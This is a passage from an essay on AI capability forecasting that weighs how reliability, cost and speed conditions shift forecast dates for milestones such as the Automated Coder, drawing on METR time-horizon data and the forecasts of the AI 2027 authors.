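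| Anything nobody had thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Cost and speed make up about a sixth of each total. Reliability has no row of its own because the first gap includes it. Lifland guessed that an AI matching the best people on RE-Bench would complete eight-hour tasks 60% of the time, and that requiring 80% would cut its horizon 3.5-fold, to about two and a half hours. Making up that difference takes 1.8 doublings of the horizon. If each doubling takes three months, the middle of the range the forecasters gave for that stage, reliability accounts for a little over five of Lifland's 18 months.

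Lifland and Jurkovic chose 80% partly because METR publishes 80% horizons and partly because they thought a superhuman coder would be less uneven than the AIs of 2025, which might have needed more than 90%. They thought that an AI with abilities as well-rounded as a human workforce's could replace it at slightly under 50%, because METR's way of timing people makes tasks look shorter than they are. They also noted that a forecaster can express any change in reliability as a change in the required horizon, which is the same exchange used in the delay rule.

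The original cost and speed estimate of 6.9 months contained a mistake. Lifland had estimated how long a 30-fold price cut would take and assumed the speedup would come with it. A correction in December 2025 counted speed and copies separately. If doubling an agent's speed is equivalent to having four times as many copies, then 30 times the copies at 30 times the speed is equivalent to 30 × 30², or 27,000, times the labor. The corrected estimates were about nine months with one set of data and 22 months with another.

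*Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains where FutureSearch's forecasters disagreed with the others. They roughly accepted the date for RE-Bench, but not the estimate of how far an AI that writes about 500 lines of code in a controlled setting would be from doing all of a leading laboratory's coding at a reasonable price and 30 times the speed. They added the most time for work without feedback and for unknown obstacles, not for cost or speed.

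Critics also objected to the list itself. *Comments on AI 2027* argues that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The row for things nobody had thought of is meant to account for these gaps, but the two groups had to guess its size, and their guesses ranged from three months to nearly 15 months.

Whether the delays add up depends on whether reliability and price improve at the same time or one after the other. Suppose an AI succeeds at a job half the time and costs ten times as much as a person. It will take nine months to reach 80% reliability, and the price of its present work will fall tenfold in 11 months. If both improve together, an AI that is reliable and affordable arrives after about 11 months. If the reliable version is itself ten times too expensive when it appears, the wait is about 20 months. AI 2027's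 method made the second assumption, which is safer when companies improve reliability by using more computing.

### From a list of gaps to one threshold

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both methods. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than AI 2027's model had, in significant part because its creators now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI for which a company would give up its software engineers. An AI that did all the coding at five times human speed could qualify but would fail AI 2027's definition.

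The new model has no list of gaps. Instead, a forecaster guesses the 80% horizon at which a company would make that choice, and this single number has to cover the reliability, cost and speed conditions. The model then converts the horizon into effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how such a guess can change. Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his new doubling time of four months, that brings the forecast forward by about six months. His median date for the Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so most of the shift came from other changes. He had also cut the doubling time from 5.5 months, and the group had added newer models and switched to METR's larger task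 suite, on which METR (2026) had re-estimated 14 of its earlier 33 models.

By August, the group doubted that a time horizon could stand for the milestone at all. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call it unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to measure uplift, the number of times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extended the trend in uplift minus 1:

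time to milestone = doubling time × log₂((uplift at milestone − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of the uplift above 1 at five months. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings. These take 21 months and end in May 2028. The definition doesn't have to specify a success rate, because failed runs, checking and waiting all lower the uplift. Requiring an uplift of 32 would move the date three or four months later. The starting uplift affects the date more. If it were 1.04, the low end of METR's February trial and roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date would move to spring 2030.

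The three authors combined this method with two others, based on horizons and on AI companies' revenue, and gave very different overall forecasts for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

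They share a definition, a model and most of their evidence, so these gaps owe little to the milestone's conditions.

### If each doubling gets easier

A single setting in the model can matter more than any of these conditions. In its note on limits, METR reports that the "doubling difficulty growth factor" can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. This setting determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less, the same or more progress than the one before.

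The main argument that doublings get easier as tasks get longer is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Someone who can run a one-month project can probably run a two-month project, but someone who can do an hour's work may not be able to do a day's work. Cotra adds that companies can break a month of work into pieces much more easily than an hour of work, so an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any size going. She doubts that this would fully work, because teams also depend on people who understand the whole project.

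METR's past data don't settle what shape future growth will take. In its original paper, an exponential curve fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR has also seen no evidence that growth is slowing, and it warns that fitting a levelling-off curve to its early part alone can produce almost any ceiling.

Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40% to 45% probability that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, 45% to 50% that all doublings take equal time, and 10% that each takes 10% more. The table applies these three cases to a milestone of one working year (2,000 hours). It starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and uses a first doubling of 3.6 months and GPT-5's curve.

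| Each doubling takes | One year at 50% | Extra delay for 80% | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | April 2028 | 4 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| the same time | October 2028 | 9 months | 29 months | 44 months |
| 10% more time than the last | April 2029 | 17 months | 6 years | 12 years |

In the first row, any number of doublings takes at most 3.6/0.1 = 36 months in total. Every horizon at every success rate becomes infinite by November 2029, so even a 99.9% requirement can't delay the milestone past that date. In the last row, the doublings needed to meet the strict conditions come at the end, when each doubling takes longest. Between the first row and the last, the looser milestone moves by only a year, while the delay from the 99.9% requirement grows from 14 months to 12 years.

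METR's range reaches 2050 because the model measures difficulty in effective compute, and its creators expect the growth of computing to slow. Each doubling needs the same amount of progress, so if growth slows, each takes longer than the last.

### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, largely because METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the three.

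They reached that date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
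| Trend in staff's own estimates of their speedup | mid-2028 |

The first date was later when the simulations also had to show a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May 2026. Several of the simple trends may be too slow because they leave out the effect of AI speeding up its own development, but staff estimates tend to be too high.

None of these methods includes a success rate, a price or a speed, because the milestone is defined by a company's choice between AI and the best human researchers. That choice combines all three conditions. For example, a hypothetical company's 1,000 researchers cost $1 billion a year and produce 8,000 sound results. The same money would buy 50,000 attempts by AI agents at $20,000 each, and if 40% succeeded, the company would get 20,000 sound results.

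At $50,000 an attempt, the AI would produce 8,000 sound results and the company would be indifferent between the AI and its researchers. If the success rate were 20%, the company would be indifferent at $25,000. A less reliable AI can therefore still qualify if it is cheap enough. But the AI with a 40% success rate also produces 30,000 unsound results, with no people left to check them. If each one wasted half the value of a sound result, the company would be left with the equivalent of 5,000 sound results and would keep its researchers. Speed matters in the same way, since agents that took a year over each result would be useless in a field where every result builds on the last.

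With this wording, forecasters don't have to choose thresholds that may turn out to be irrelevant. But no company will actually face the choice, because companies use people and AI together. Two observers with the same data could disagree about what a company would prefer, and its preference would depend on how many chips it has and how far ahead it looks. A 99% requirement is harder to forecast, but it is easier to check whether it has been met.

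Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts most of METR's findings but rejects the conclusions the forecasters draw from them. METR studied whether AI is automating AI research, but people who expect slow progress mostly dispute the next step, from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that beats experts at nearly everything, because that may require data from outside AI research. Tadepalli also suspects that some of the acceleration came from more computing for experiments, which METR distinguishes from computing for training. The first objection affects the 35% to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 but not the 2027 date for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The second would affect both.

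### Forecasts checked against outcomes

Forecasts of time horizons have been wrong in both directions, usually by less than a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had considered an eight-hour 50% horizon by August 2025 a serious possibility. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours, and by METR's estimates models reached eight hours about six months later. The same post measured a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, which would have put the eight-hour horizon in April 2026, two months too late.

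AI 2027's fastest line had the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but the best actual horizon was about an eighth of that. After GPT-5 came out, a reader replying to tdo doubted that any model would reach four hours in time. Closing an eightfold gap takes three doublings, or 11 months at the November pace. METR's November figure implies an 80% horizon of two to seven hours, so the forecast seems to have come true about a year late.

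Cotra's January 2026 forecast has held up better than she expected. Her median was 24 hours, a little above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat under 20. She gave a 20% chance to less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than about 40. In March she guessed over 100 hours. Extending the November figure of 27 hours to the end of December at the same pace gives about 35, which is inside her January range and far below her March guess.

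The comparison is uncertain because Cotra had METR's older, easier tasks in mind. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50% horizon of public models on easily checked software tasks at between a month and several years, as of 1 March 2026. That estimate included a cost condition, since it allowed the AI to spend as much as a person would cost. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 at the time was 12 hours. Going from 12 hours to a month equals 14 months of progress at the November pace, which is more than the step from a 50% to an 80% success rate. A forecaster who specified the success rate but not the kind of task would therefore have left out the larger factor.

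Progress as a whole is harder to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, an event that the scenario put 20 months away would take 31 months. But in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario, even though the benchmarks that were supposed to predict this contribution had lagged.

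*METR Time Horizons* made a similar mistake at the start of 2026. It forecast the growth of horizons fairly well, although it expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, which hadn't happened by November. It was much less accurate about which horizon would matter. It guessed that AI would roughly double the speed of research inside AI companies once models had horizons of about six months, which it expected in early 2028. METR's best estimate was that the pace of Anthropic's progress had already doubled by October 2026, when public models had a 50% horizon of about a day. AI may not account for all of that doubling, and Anthropic's internal models are ahead of public ones, but a day is still far short of six months.

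### Months or decades

People who think the conditions matter little can point to the rule, which at the November pace adds about nine months for 80% reliability and about 11 for a tenfold price gap. AI 2027's requirement of 30-fold speed added six to 14 months to its forecasts, even with the forecasters' original arithmetic. Changes unrelated to the milestone's wording were just as large. In May 2025, Lifland's better treatment of diminishing returns to research moved one median by 13 months, and a programming error discovered that December had moved another by about nine. The November forecasts of 2027, which relied most on METR's report about Anthropic, moved Lifland's expectations by more than two years, since he had previously put the less demanding Automated Coder in 2030.

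Others doubt that an AI that succeeds half the time is nearly finished. Karpathy's experience with self-driving cars suggests that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, is a separate project. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI is growing far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. A lenient standard can also make a date earlier by as much as a strict one makes it later. In one analysis, measuring AI against METR's contractors instead of a fixed 50% success rate brought the date for month-long tasks forward by about four years.

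The evidence suggests that requiring about 80% reliability delays a forecast date by months, or by a year or two if reliability on messy work keeps lagging. Requiring human-level cost adds a similar delay for a single well-defined ability, because prices have fallen so fast. The delay from requiring 99% reliability or more is not yet known. It is 11 months if horizon doublings get slightly easier and six years if they get slightly harder, and METR can't measure a 99% horizon to find out which curve applies. If the failures recur on every attempt, longer horizons might not remove them at all, in which case the rule would no longer apply.

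Kokotajlo's 90% date for the Automated Coder is 2030. Lifland's is 2070, which would require progress to slow a great deal. If horizons doubled only every two years, the step from 50% to 80% reliability would take five years and the step to 99% would take 16. Someone who expects the 2026 pace to continue would add a few months to a forecast for the conditions, while someone who expects progress to stall first would add decades.
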